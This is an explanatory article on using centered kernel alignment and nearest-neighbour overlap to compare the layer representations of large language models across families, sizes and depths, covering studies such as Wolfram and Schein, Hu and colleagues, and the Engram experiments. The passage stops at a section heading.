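# Comparing the internal representations of large language models across families and sizes with centered kernel alignment

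## What does a CKA score between two language models measure?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly two neural networks arrange the same inputs in their internal activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proposed it for comparing networks that started training from different random weights or had different designs. Researchers have since applied it to large language models from different developers to find out whether separately trained models organise text in the same way. Interpreting a score requires knowing which differences between two models lower it and which do not affect it.

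### One matrix per layer

A decoder-only language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark, and each developer's tokenizer splits text differently. The model holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and passes these vectors through a stack of transformer blocks. Each block adds to every vector an update computed from that token and the ones before it. A layer here means one whole block, and the representation at that layer is the vector that leaves the block. The layer's width is the number of coordinates in that vector.

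*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compares 24 models, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with 32 layers, Google's Gemma-2-9B with 42 and Llama-3.1-70B with 80. A model's scale is its number of parameters, the values set during training, so "8B" in a name means eight billion parameters. Models from one developer that share a design and a training recipe form a family, such as Llama 3 or Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Families are useful because scale varies within them while most other things stay roughly fixed. For example, *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) uses 23 models from six families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and relies on Qwen2.5 to study the effect of scale because it offered six sizes. All 23 are base models, meaning they have not yet been trained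 to follow instructions.

To compare two models, a researcher feeds both the same n prompts. Each prompt produces one vector per token at every layer, and the researcher reduces these to one vector per prompt, commonly by taking the last token's vector or the mean. This step is called pooling, and the choice of method affects the results. For each layer, stacking the n vectors as rows gives a matrix with n rows and as many columns as the layer is wide. Llama-3.1-8B yields 32 such matrices and Gemma-2-9B yields 42.

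If X is one of Llama's matrices and Y is one of Gemma's, row 17 of X and row 17 of Y belong to the same prompt, but column 17 of X has nothing to do with column 17 of Y. The two matrices usually don't even have the same number of columns. Wolfram and Schein point out that two networks could produce the same activations except for the order of the axes or some flipped signs, and nobody would want to count that as a difference.

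CKA avoids this problem by first comparing prompts with each other inside each model, and then comparing the models. The inner product of two rows of X measures how similar two prompts are in the first model. A Gram matrix contains these inner products for every pair of prompts. It has n rows and n columns regardless of the layer's width, so with 2,048 prompts both models give a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix, and the entries correspond one to one. Neuroscientists had long compared brain recordings using matrices like this, and Kornblith and colleagues took the idea from them.

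### The formula

Linear CKA, the version that uses plain inner products, takes four steps.

1. Centre the columns: subtract from each column of X its mean over the n prompts, and do the same for Y.
2. Form the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ.
3. Take their overlap ⟨K, L⟩: multiply the two tables entry by entry and add everything up.
4. Divide by the sizes of the two tables, where the size ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

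Written out, with an equivalent form on the right:

**CKA(X, Y) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)**

Centring matters because the vectors in a layer may share a large common component. If they do, every entry of the uncentred Gram matrix is a large positive number, and any two such matrices look alike. Subtracting the mean leaves only the differences between prompts.

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices when each is unrolled into a single long vector. It equals 1 when one centred matrix is a multiple of the other. It cannot go below 0, because the numerator in the right-hand form is a sum of squares, and it equals 0 only when every coordinate of X is uncorrelated with every coordinate of Y over the prompts. Finite samples almost never produce an exact 0, even from unrelated representations, so Hu and colleagues use a debiased estimator.

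*RL's Razor* (2025) gives the form with Gram matrices. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which applies the measure to the last-token activations of 14 language models, gives the form on the right. The two are equal because multiplying two Gram matrices entry by entry and summing gives the same total as taking the dot product of every column of X with every column of Y, squaring each result, and summing. The right-hand form takes less computation when there are more prompts than coordinates.

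The kernel in CKA is the function that scores the similarity of two prompts. Linear CKA uses the inner product, but other functions also work, such as one that falls off with distance so that close pairs count for more. Kornblith and colleagues tried this and found similar results in most of their experiments, so they kept the linear version as the default.

### A worked example

Suppose four prompts have the centred features (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in model A, which has width 2. In model B, which has width 1, their features are 1, −1, 0 and 0. The two Gram matrices are:

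| Prompt | A: 1 | A: 2 | A: 3 | A: 4 | B: 1 | B: 2 | B: 3 | B: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the four entries in the top left corner are nonzero in both tables, and each contributes 1, so the overlap is 4. Table A has eight entries of magnitude 1, so its size is √8 = 2.828. Table B has four such entries, so its size is √4 = 2. The score is 4 / (2.828 × 2) = 0.707.

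A CKA score can be higher than the share of variance two models have in common, so a score of 0.7 should not be read as "70 percent the same". For example, model A might separate prompt 1 from prompt 2 along one axis and prompt 3 from prompt 4 along another, with half of its variance on each. If model B has the first contrast but places prompts 3 and 4 on the same point, it lacks an axis that holds half of A's variance, yet the score is 0.707. More generally, when A spreads its variance evenly over m axes and B keeps r of them, the score is √(r/m), so B could lack three quarters of A's axes and still score 0.5.

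### What leaves the score unchanged

Rotating all the vectors of one model does not change the CKA score. If U is a rotation, then UUᵀ is the identity matrix, so the Gram matrix of the rotated representation is XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The same is true of reflections, reordered axes and flipped signs. Uniform scaling does not change the score either, because multiplying X by a constant c multiplies K by c², and the division in step 4 cancels this factor.

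A general invertible linear map M can change the CKA score. It may stretch some directions and squeeze others, and it turns the Gram matrix XXᵀ into XMMᵀXᵀ, which is usually different. In the four-prompt example, tripling the first coordinate of model A raises the score from 0.707 to 0.994, because the axis that A shares with B now carries nearly all of A's variance. Shrinking that coordinate to a third of its original size lowers the score to 0.110. Both changes can be undone exactly, so neither adds or removes information.

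CKA's sensitivity to invertible linear maps is not obviously a good property, because a network's next layer can absorb the inverse of such a map into its weights and leave the network's outputs unchanged. This is a reason to want a measure that is invariant to all invertible linear maps, as older measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) are. Kornblith and colleagues give two arguments against requiring this invariance.

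The first is a theorem. If a layer is at least as wide as the number of inputs, and the inputs' vectors are linearly independent, then some invertible linear map carries that representation exactly onto any other of the same kind. A measure whose score doesn't change under such maps must therefore give every pair of these representations the same score. This situation is common with language models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), for example, compares language and vision models on 1,024 inputs, using representations with up to eight times as many coordinates.

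Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the amount of variance along a direction carries information. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains these networks, learns first along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar high-variance directions. CKA therefore weights each direction by its variance in both models, while CCA counts all directions equally. This reasoning seems right, but the weighting means that a few high-variance directions can determine the score. In the image classifiers they examined, the subspace that two networks shared in the second-to-last layer had about ten dimensions, which is also the number of classes in the dataset. The original objection also still applies, because two networks with identical outputs can have a low CKA.

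"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" proposed CKA for matching layers between networks. The paper tested it on ten small image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one in the same position. Linear CKA picked that layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best variant of CCA. The paper also used CKA to compare networks with different widths, depths and training data.

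CKA's advantage over the other measures was much smaller, and sometimes reversed, on translation encoders, the only transformers tested. All the measures did reasonably well on them. When the vectors were read after each sublayer had added its update, which is the closest setting in the study to how researchers now read language models, linear CKA found the right sublayer 73.6% of the time and one version of CCA found it 95.2% of the time. That test used 75,804 tokens, too many for the theorem about wide layers to apply. The 99.3% result comes from small convolutional networks, so it is weak evidence for trusting CKA over its rivals on language models.

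### Neighbours instead of distances

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) uses a looser measure, mutual k-NN overlap. For each input, this measure compares the k nearest neighbours among the other inputs in model A's representations with those in model B's. The input's score is the fraction of neighbours that the two sets share, and the score for the pair of representations is the mean over all inputs. A score of 1 means that every input has the same k nearest neighbours in both models.

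Wolfram and Schein give an example with k = 10 and 2,048 web texts. For one text about ice climbing, the ten nearest neighbours at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and the ten at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B share seven texts, so this text scores 0.7. Two random lists would share 10/2,047 of their entries on average, or about 0.005.

Like CKA, mutual k-NN overlap does not change under rotation or uniform scaling. A CKA score depends on the sizes of the inner products between all pairs of inputs, including unrelated prompts, while mutual k-NN overlap depends only on which inputs are nearest neighbors. Huh and colleagues defend this looser measure by remarking that the precise similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not be critical.

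The mutual k-NN score also depends on the number of inputs. With 1,024 texts, the ten nearest neighbours of a text may be only loosely related to it, while with millions they are close matches. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) compared a vision model with a language model and found that the overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image-caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap stayed stable when k was set to one hundredth of the number of pairs. Pairs of models of the same modality did not show the drop, which is reassuring for comparisons among language models, but a mutual k-NN score is still hard to interpret without knowing k and the number of inputs.

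### Which layer with which

Both measures compare one layer of one model with one layer of the other. Comparing two whole models therefore produces a table of scores, the layer-similarity matrix, with a row for every layer of the first model and a column for every layer of the second. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the table has 32 × 42 = 1,344 scores. Any such measure can be used to compute them. Wolfram and Schein use mutual k-NN overlap and call the table an affinity matrix.

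Since models have different numbers of layers, researchers match their layers by relative depth, a layer's position divided by the number of layers in its model. Layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B is at 30/32 = 0.94 and layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B is at 40/42 = 0.95, a close match. Layers 10 and 20, the pair in the ice-climbing example, are at 0.31 and 0.48, a much looser match. Conventions vary a little. Hu and colleagues report their main results at 25%, 50% and 75% of each model's depth. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) take 16 evenly spaced blocks and count the first as 0% and the second-to-last as 100%.

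Many papers then reduce the table to a single number. Some take the score at a fixed relative depth. Others, including Huh and colleagues, instead take the highest score in the table, which measures whether some layer of one model resembles some layer of the other. That maximum tends to grow with the number of layer pairs, so deep models have an advantage that doesn't come from what they represent.

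### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the interest in these scores comes from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks with different training objectives, data and even modalities, such as images and text, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality" in their representations. It predicts more similarity as models become larger and more capable. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave. In this analogy, the training data are the shadows on the wall, and the models recover the world that casts them.

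Besides a survey of earlier work, the evidence came mainly from two experiments that measured mutual k-NN overlap at k = 10. In the first, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places and sorted the models by how many of 19 image tasks each could solve. The models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. The second experiment compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, giving the image to the vision model and the caption to the language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbour lists overlapped with those of the vision models.

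The overlap rose to only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. Chance would give about 0.01, so the two kinds of model clearly have something in common, but on average more than eight in ten neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with large differences still to explain.

They also offered a theoretical argument about where the convergence might end. They assumed a world of discrete events, where each observation (a picture or a sentence) corresponds to exactly one event, and a model that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under some further conditions, the inner product of the model's representations of two observations equals a constant plus their pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often the observations occur together than they would by chance. This holds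 for both pictures and sentences, so a vision model and a language model of this kind would end up with the same Gram matrix up to a constant.

Centring removes the constant, so CKA would be exactly 1 at this endpoint and might be expected to rise as models approach it. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend when they tried CKA, which was part of their reason for turning to nearest neighbours. They argue that CKA is too strict about unrelated inputs. That is a sensible reason to change the measure, but it means that a theory about whole Gram matrices is being tested on small neighbourhoods. Gröger and colleagues have since proposed the weaker claim that models converge on local neighbourhood relationships, which fits the evidence more closely. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes that claim too, and treats what exactly converges as the central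 question.

Neither experiment compared two language models. Language models are in one respect an easier case for the hypothesis than images and captions, because both models receive the same text and probably learned from much of the same internet data. The hypothesis predicts high scores between language models, but overlapping training data could also produce them.

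## Do layers at the same relative depth match across model families?

Layers at the same relative depth mostly match across model families, but the match is loose. The best evidence comes from the broadest comparison, which Wolfram and Schein ran across 24 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Their central result uses mutual k-NN overlap rather than CKA. Studies that use CKA find a similar pattern on narrower sets of inputs.

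### Twenty-four models and 2,048 web texts

The 24 models come from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII, the Abu Dhabi institute that makes the Falcon models. They have 1 to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. Sixteen are base models, and the other eight are instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow instructions. One of the 24, Falcon Mamba, isn't a transformer. It carries information from token to token in a running state instead of looking back at earlier tokens.

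Wolfram and Schein fed every model the same 2,048 texts from OpenWebText, mostly news articles. From each layer they kept the vector of the last token, the only one that can draw on the whole text. They measured the similarity between layers by mutual k-NN overlap with k = 10, treating two texts as near when their vectors point in similar directions. Comparing every pair of models gives 276 layer-similarity matrices.

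The paper makes two claims about these tables. Layers at different depths of one model tend to have different neighbour lists, and layers at corresponding depths of two models tend to have similar ones. The second claim would mean little without the first. If a text kept the same neighbours at every layer, perhaps because they all shared an obvious topic, two models would agree everywhere in the table, regardless of depth. When both claims hold, the table has diagonal structure.

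The text about ice climbing illustrates both. Its lists of ten neighbours in Llama-3.1-8B (layer 10) and Gemma-2-9B (layer 20) share seven texts, including the top three. At layer 30 of Llama, the list has none of the ten texts from layer 10, but it shares six with the list at layer 40 of Gemma. Wolfram and Schein noticed that many texts on the early lists end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so a superficial feature of the final words may explain that overlap. They found no similar feature in the late lists. Even if the early overlap has this explanation, it is still surprising that two separately trained models both group texts by such a feature at one stage and both stop later.

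The example only partly fits proportional matching. Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40 are at almost the same relative depth, but Llama's layer 10 (31%) and Gemma's layer 20 (48%) are not. Proportional matching would pair Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13. Matching layers by how many remain before the output fits both pairs exactly, since Llama's layer 10 and Gemma's layer 20 each have 22 layers after them, and layers 30 and 40 each have two. One text isn't enough to decide between these rules. It shows that Gemma's layer 20 is a good match for Llama's layer 10, but not that it is the best one.

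Across all the model pairs, relative depth predicts the most similar layer reasonably well. For each layer of one model, Wolfram and Schein plotted the depth of the most similar layer in the other, and the curve stayed fairly close to equal relative depth in every pair. When they stretched all the similarity tables to the same square shape and averaged them, the diagonal remained. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, it also appeared at every number of nearest neighbours k they tried, down to one. The diagonal depends on the input texts. Random strings of characters don't produce it, and instruction prompts can change the pattern in late layers.

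Wolfram and Schein claim only that some property of the representations follows this pattern, and one suitable measure is enough to establish that. They don't argue that neighbour lists are the correct way to compare representations. They also mention earlier studies that found no diagonal using other measures, so the result doesn't necessarily carry over to CKA.

### The generalized diagonal

A table for models with 42 and 32 layers isn't square, so it has no ordinary diagonal. Wolfram and Schein therefore define a generalized diagonal. Let the deeper model have n layers and the shallower one m. The cell for layer i of the deeper model and layer j of the shallower one is on the generalized diagonal when

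**j ≤ i ≤ j + (n − m)**

For example, if the two models have 42 and 32 layers, layer 10 of the shallower model is paired with layers 10 to 20 of the deeper one. If both models have the same number of layers, each layer is paired only with the same-numbered layer, which gives the ordinary diagonal.

In all 276 pairs, the mean score inside this band was higher than the mean outside it. An ordinary t-test gives p-values no larger than 8 × 10⁻⁷, but it wrongly treats the table's cells as independent. Each block only adds an update to the vectors it receives, so the vectors at layer 11 resemble those at layer 10, and neighbouring cells have similar scores.

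Wolfram and Schein address this with a block bootstrap. They draw overlapping blocks of 5 × 5 cells from the table at random, with replacement, and piece them together into a scrambled table of the original size. This keeps the resemblance between neighbouring cells but loses the large-scale layout. They make 100,000 scrambled tables for each pair of models and calculate the difference between the band and the rest of each table. The p-value is the fraction of scrambled tables in which this difference is at least as large as in the real table.

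For most pairs, no scrambled table had a difference as large as the real one. The largest p-value for any pair was 0.00484, or 0.0154 with blocks of 10 × 10 cells. The claim that every pair has diagonal structure fails if even one pair lacks it, so the largest p-value applies to the whole claim, with no correction needed for running 276 tests.

This is convincing up to a point, but the band can be very wide. For each of the shallower model's m layers, it includes n − m + 1 of the deeper model's n layers, so it covers (n − m + 1)/n of the table.

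| Models | Layers | Share of the table inside the band | Partners of the shallower model's middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | 32 and 32 | 3% | layer 16 (50% depth) |
| Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B | 42 and 32 | 26% | layers 16 to 26 (38% to 62%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B | 80 and 32 | 61% | layers 16 to 64 (20% to 80%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.2-1B | 80 and 16 | 81% | layers 8 to 72 (10% to 90%) |

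When one model has 80 layers and the other 32, most of the table counts as part of the diagonal. A significant result then means only that the two corners where early layers of one model are compared with late layers of the other have lower scores on average than the rest of the table.

The band also can't distinguish between different rules for matching layers. Its edges are i = j, which pairs layers at the same distance from the input, and i = j + (n − m), which pairs layers at the same distance from the output. Both pairs in the ice-climbing example lie exactly on the second edge, and the line of equal relative depth runs between the two edges. For models with similar numbers of layers, these rules nearly coincide and the test is precise. For models with very different numbers of layers, the evidence for proportional matching comes from the plots of best-matching layers, which the bootstrap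 does not test.

### Layer compression

In Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B, matching layers are not always at the same relative depth. The early layers match almost one to one. A long run of Llama's middle layers resembles a short run of Mistral's, as if the smaller model had compressed them. The late layers all resemble each other to some degree, so the diagonal fades there. Wolfram and Schein consider this pattern typical and estimate that the first 15 to 20 layers generally correspond one to one.

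That estimate is hard to reconcile with equal relative depth when two models differ this much in depth. Layer 15 is 47% of the way through Mistral-7B but only 19% of the way through Llama-3.1-70B. If layers in this pair matched one to one up to that point, Mistral's remaining 17 layers would have to cover the larger model's remaining 65, or nearly four each. Counting layers from the input would then be a better guide than relative depth for the first half of the smaller model. Wolfram and Schein also report that no pair strays far from proportion, so either the one-to-one stretch is shorter here or they use "far" loosely.

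Their tentative explanation is that language models of all sizes have to parse their input and need a similar number of layers to do it. The middle layers could be doing more abstract and optional work, which a small model does in fewer layers. This fits earlier research that found different functions at different depths, but it is still a conjecture because neighbour lists show only which layers resemble each other, not what those layers compute.

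### CKA scores along the diagonal

Hu and colleagues ran the closest CKA counterpart to this experiment. They used 23 base models with 16 to 64 layers from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2, DeepSeek-LLM and Pythia families. Larger models don't always have more layers; Qwen2.5-3B has 36, while Qwen2.5-7B has 28. Hu and colleagues compared representations of single words rather than whole documents, in two ways.

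The within-concept comparison uses one word at a time, in many contexts. Hu and colleagues chose 40 words, from abstract ones like "belief" to concrete ones like "carpet", and collected 100 Wikipedia passages for each. They kept the vector at the word's position, or the mean over its tokens if the tokenizer split it. For each word, every layer of a model gives a 100-by-100 Gram matrix of the similarities between the word's representations in different passages. A high CKA between two models means that context changes the word's representation in a similar pattern in both.

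The between-concept comparison uses about 300 words in one context. The words are in three groups of 100, according to how closely they cluster in an older word-embedding model. Hu and colleagues put each word at the end of the same short template, such as "Thinking of the conceptual category of", because the word's vector can reflect only the text before it. Of the six templates, one is neutral and the others bring up the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. The Gram matrix records which words have similar representations in a model, and CKA measures how similar two models' matrices are.

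Hu and colleagues added permutation calibration to the debiased estimator to further guard against scores inflated by the small number of inputs. They shuffled the pairing of the inputs 200 times, took a high quantile of the resulting scores as a threshold γ, and rescaled the observed score to (CKA − γ)/(1 − γ), setting scores below γ to 0. If γ were 0.10, an observed score of 0.73 would become 0.70.

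In both comparisons, the high scores were on and near the diagonal. Hu and colleagues plotted the scores at matched relative depth for eight pairs of models. For most pairs, CKA stayed above 0.7 at all depths, with a modest drop near the final layers. Alignment was also largely stable between Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which come from different developers.

Some of this agreement could come from the words alone, since both models receive the same ones. Hu and colleagues tested this for the between-concept comparison by randomly mixing the words across the six templates, which keeps the words and their positions but removes the common context. The scores between models were much lower than with real contexts, and the gap widened in deeper layers. The agreement in later layers therefore seems to depend on how the models combine a word with its context, not just on the word itself.

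These results are good evidence that CKA can be high at matched depth, but weaker evidence that the similarity depends on relative depth. Hu and colleagues interpolated the tables to fit models with different numbers of layers, and they did not run a test like the block bootstrap. They also describe a block structure in the tables, which suggests that a layer scores about as high against several neighbouring layers of the other model as against the layer at the same relative depth. Eight pairs are a small sample of the 253 possible among 23 models. Some of the models are also closely related, since Mistral made its three Ministral models by cutting down Mistral-Small-24B and training the results to imitate it.

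Murphy and Brostow compared many more pairs of models, computing debiased CKA for all 207 cross-family pairs among 23 base models, including newer families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Their inputs were 1,456 English words, each represented by its average last-token vector over text snippets ending in that word. At 87% depth the mean score was 0.76, in line with Hu and colleagues. But they compared only layers at matched depths, so we can't tell from this score how much lower the scores are between layers at different relative depths.

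*Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, a small solo project on the forum LessWrong, found much lower scores. It applied debiased CKA to 10,000 texts from the Pile, a mixed collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers, and compared models with 1 to 3 billion parameters at nine depths each. In the four cross-family comparisons, the highest score for any pair of layers was between 0.18 and 0.22, compared with 0.91 for two Llama models. None of 500 random shuffles reached the cross-family scores, so the similarity between families is real but weak.

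CKA similarity peaked in late layers, then dropped sharply at the end. The best match between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B paired layer 18 of 26 in Gemma (69% depth) with layer 23 of 28 in Qwen (82% depth). With only nine depths compared per model, that difference is about one step.

This was the author's first interpretability project and it covers only small models, so it deserves less weight than the larger studies. Still, the gap between 0.2 and 0.7 is too large to ignore. Model size alone probably doesn't explain it, because Hu and colleagues also included models this small. The most obvious difference is the input, which was mixed documents for the 0.2 result and single words in controlled settings for the 0.7 result. A few extreme values can also lower CKA. Murphy and Brostow's mean rose from 0.76 to 0.88 when they clipped the activations at the 95th percentile. So far, "above 0.7"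 describes how models represent words, and it may not hold for arbitrary text.

### Which depths agree most?

The studies also disagree about which layers are most alike across models. Wolfram and Schein found that a layer's best match in another model scored about as high for middle layers as for the earliest or latest ones. The earliest and latest layers might be expected to match best, because the earliest are close to the shared input and the latest are close to the shared task of predicting the next token. Wolfram and Schein contrast their result with that of Wu and colleagues (2020), who compared an earlier generation of language models and found more agreement in early layers than in late ones.

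*Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) reports that the representations of five models are less similar in the middle of the network than at either end. It measures the distances between passages at each depth in each model, using two sets of 160 prose passages, and then computes the rank correlation between two models' distances. Before the first block, the mean correlation over the ten pairs of models was 0.90 or more, mainly because the same words appear in both models' inputs. It fell to between 0.33 and 0.45 in the middle of the network, with the lowest point at 25% depth, and rose to about 0.65 at the final layer.

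A flat profile and a dip can both be right, because mutual k-NN overlap depends only on near neighbours, while the rank correlation depends on the distances between all passages. At mid-depth, two models could place the same texts close together but differ in how they arrange the texts overall. But Hu and colleagues' CKA scores also depend on all pairs of inputs, and they stay high in the middle layers, so the choice of inputs probably matters too. Any claim that models are most similar in early, middle or late layers should therefore specify the measure and the type of text.

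### When relative depth fails

One explanation for proportional matching is that a deeper model spreads the same sequence of steps over more layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) supports this using linear maps instead of CKA. It fits maps from the layers of one model to those of another with a different number of layers, and finds that layers at the same relative depth correspond most closely.

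*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports the same stretching in a setting where the steps are known. It compares transformers of different depths, all trained on the same artificial data, with a theoretical network that does the required computation in a fixed number of steps. The profile of similarity from layer to layer kept its general shape across depths, as long as the transformer had enough layers to do the computation. The correspondence is less exact between real models. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) found that each layer corresponds to a band of layers in the other model.

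If the stretching explanation is right, relative depth is a stand-in for how much of its processing a model has done by a given layer. Matching layers by relative depth should then fail for two models that distribute their processing differently across layers. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) provide a test of this in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, although they aimed to build a better model.

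A language model normally needs several layers to recognise a name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", because it has to combine the tokens step by step. Cheng and colleagues added a module called Engram that replaces part of this work with a lookup. For each token, Engram looks up the last two or three tokens in a large table and adds the vectors stored for that sequence to the token's representation. A learned gate reduces the vectors' contribution when they don't fit the context.

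Cheng and colleagues trained two 27-billion-parameter models, one with Engram modules at layers 2 and 15 and a baseline without them. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. The Engram model has fewer of these subnetworks, which frees 5.7 billion parameters for its lookup table. Both models have 30 layers and saw the same training data in the same order. If relative depth determined which layers match, layer 5 of one model should match layer 5 of the other.

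To find the actual match, Cheng and colleagues computed CKA with a debiased estimator between every layer of the Engram model and every layer of the baseline. As inputs they used named entities in sentences, and they took the vector of each entity's last token. For each Engram layer j, they selected the five baseline layers i with the highest scores S_ij and averaged their positions, weighted by the scores:

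**a_j = Σ S_ij · i / Σ S_ij**

The result, a_j, is the effective depth of Engram layer j, expressed as a layer of the baseline. Suppose the five best matches for some layer were baseline layers 10 to 14, with scores of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.82. The scores multiplied by their layer numbers add up to 49.52 and the scores add up to 4.10, so the effective depth is 49.52/4.10, or about 12.1.

Over a wide range of layers, the Engram model's representations best matched those of deeper layers in the baseline. For example, layer 5 of the Engram model, 17% of the way through, best matched about layer 12 of the baseline, 40% of the way through.

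The index is a rough measure. If the five highest scores are close together, as in the example, the weights hardly matter and a_j is roughly the mean position of the five layers. The index is also biased near the ends of the network. If you compared the baseline with itself, the five best matches for layer 1 would probably be layers 1 to 5, giving an effective depth of about 3 instead of 1.

Layer 5 is far enough from the input to avoid most of this bias. Even if its five best matches in such a self-comparison were layers 5 to 9, the index would be only about 7. So the bias is unlikely to explain a value of 12, although a second baseline with different random starting weights would be a better control than this arithmetic.

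Another measurement in the same study supports the shift. Cheng and colleagues applied each model's final output step to its intermediate representations and compared the resulting predictions with the model's final one. In the early layers, the Engram model's predictions were closer to its final prediction than the baseline's were to its own.

Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Lngram*, found a smaller shift with a similar module that builds its lookup keys from the model's internal representations instead of the tokens. Several middle layers of their 24-layer model matched baseline layers two or three positions deeper, as measured by the same kind of index. A version with one layer fewer still beat the 24-layer baseline on average over five benchmarks, by 52.1% to 51.5%, but did worse on two of them. The margin is small, but it fits the idea that the lookup reduces the depth the model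 needs.

None of the models in the cross-family comparisons has a lookup memory like this, so Engram doesn't undermine those results. But it suggests that matching at equal relative depth is a pattern among similarly built models and may not hold for others. If a study compares layers only at fixed relative depths, a low CKA score can mean that two models have similar representations at different depths. For example, comparing layer 5 of the Engram model with layer 5 of its baseline would miss the better match seven layers later.

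## Is similarity governed by size, family or capability?

Models from the same family usually have more similar representations than models from different families, while size seems to matter little above about a billion parameters. The effect of capability is harder to isolate. Hu and colleagues found that exam scores predict similarity much better than size does, but models with higher scores also tend to be newer and trained on more text.

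### Exceptions within a family

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) used CKA to compare language models of different sizes from one family. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before. They chose Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI built for studying how models change with scale. Every Pythia model is trained on the same text in the same order, so differences between sizes can't come from the data.

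Brown and colleagues computed CKA within and between Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Since these models share a tokenizer, the researchers could skip pooling and treat every token as a separate input. They calculated a debiased estimate on each of 1,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and averaged the results.

The layers of Pythia-6.9B fall into blocks, with relatively high CKA within a block and relatively low CKA between blocks. The first three layers form one block, the final layer is separate from the rest, and the layers in between form one large block.

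The same blocks appear in comparisons between sizes. Early layers match well, possibly because every model first has to reassemble words and phrases that the tokenizer has split, such as "birthday party". The middle layers of Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B are also substantially similar to those of Pythia-6.9B.

Pythia-2.8B is an exception to this pattern, because its middle layers have low CKA with those of every other model in the study that has at least a billion parameters. The first block of similar layers has three layers in the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models but two in Pythia-2.8B, so the 2.8B model's representations seem to diverge from the rest of the family by the third layer. Depth doesn't explain this, because Pythia-6.9B also has 32 layers, and Pythia-1B has similar representations to Pythia-6.9B despite having only 16.

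Brown and colleagues suggest that attention head size could be responsible. An attention head is the part of a block that gathers information from earlier tokens. Each head in Pythia-2.8B uses 80 coordinates, compared with 128 in the 1.4B and 6.9B models and 256 in the 1B model. But the 1B and 6.9B models match despite a twofold difference in head size, so this explanation works only if head size affects similarity when heads are small but not when they are large.

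The downloadable Pythia-2.8B model may also be faulty. Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2024) left it out of their comparison in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* because its results were inconsistent with those of neighbouring Pythia sizes. They suspect a corrupted file or a failed training run. A failed run is hard to reconcile with Pythia's benchmark results, which improve steadily with size. Training a second 2.8B model from new random weights would help settle the question.

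Whatever the cause, a shared design, tokenizer and training set did not guarantee similar middle layers. The exception also shows that comparing only two models reveals little about the effect of size. A researcher who compared only Pythia-2.8B with Pythia-6.9B might conclude that similarity drops sharply between neighbouring sizes, or, with Pythia-1.4B instead, that size hardly matters.

Gemma 3 is another exception. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) reports linear CKA for 23 models from eight families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Potter and colleagues used the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia prompts and averaged the score over all pairs of layers. Models from the same family tended to score higher, but the 4B and 12B versions of Gemma 3 had the lowest score of all 276 pairs, at 0.106. That pair still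 scored lowest, at 0.288, when the researchers matched each layer with its most similar counterpart.

Gemma models also scored low against other families, so the cause may be something about the Gemma models rather than the difference in size. One possible cause is extreme activation values, since a few of them can dominate a CKA score.

### Size with family held fixed

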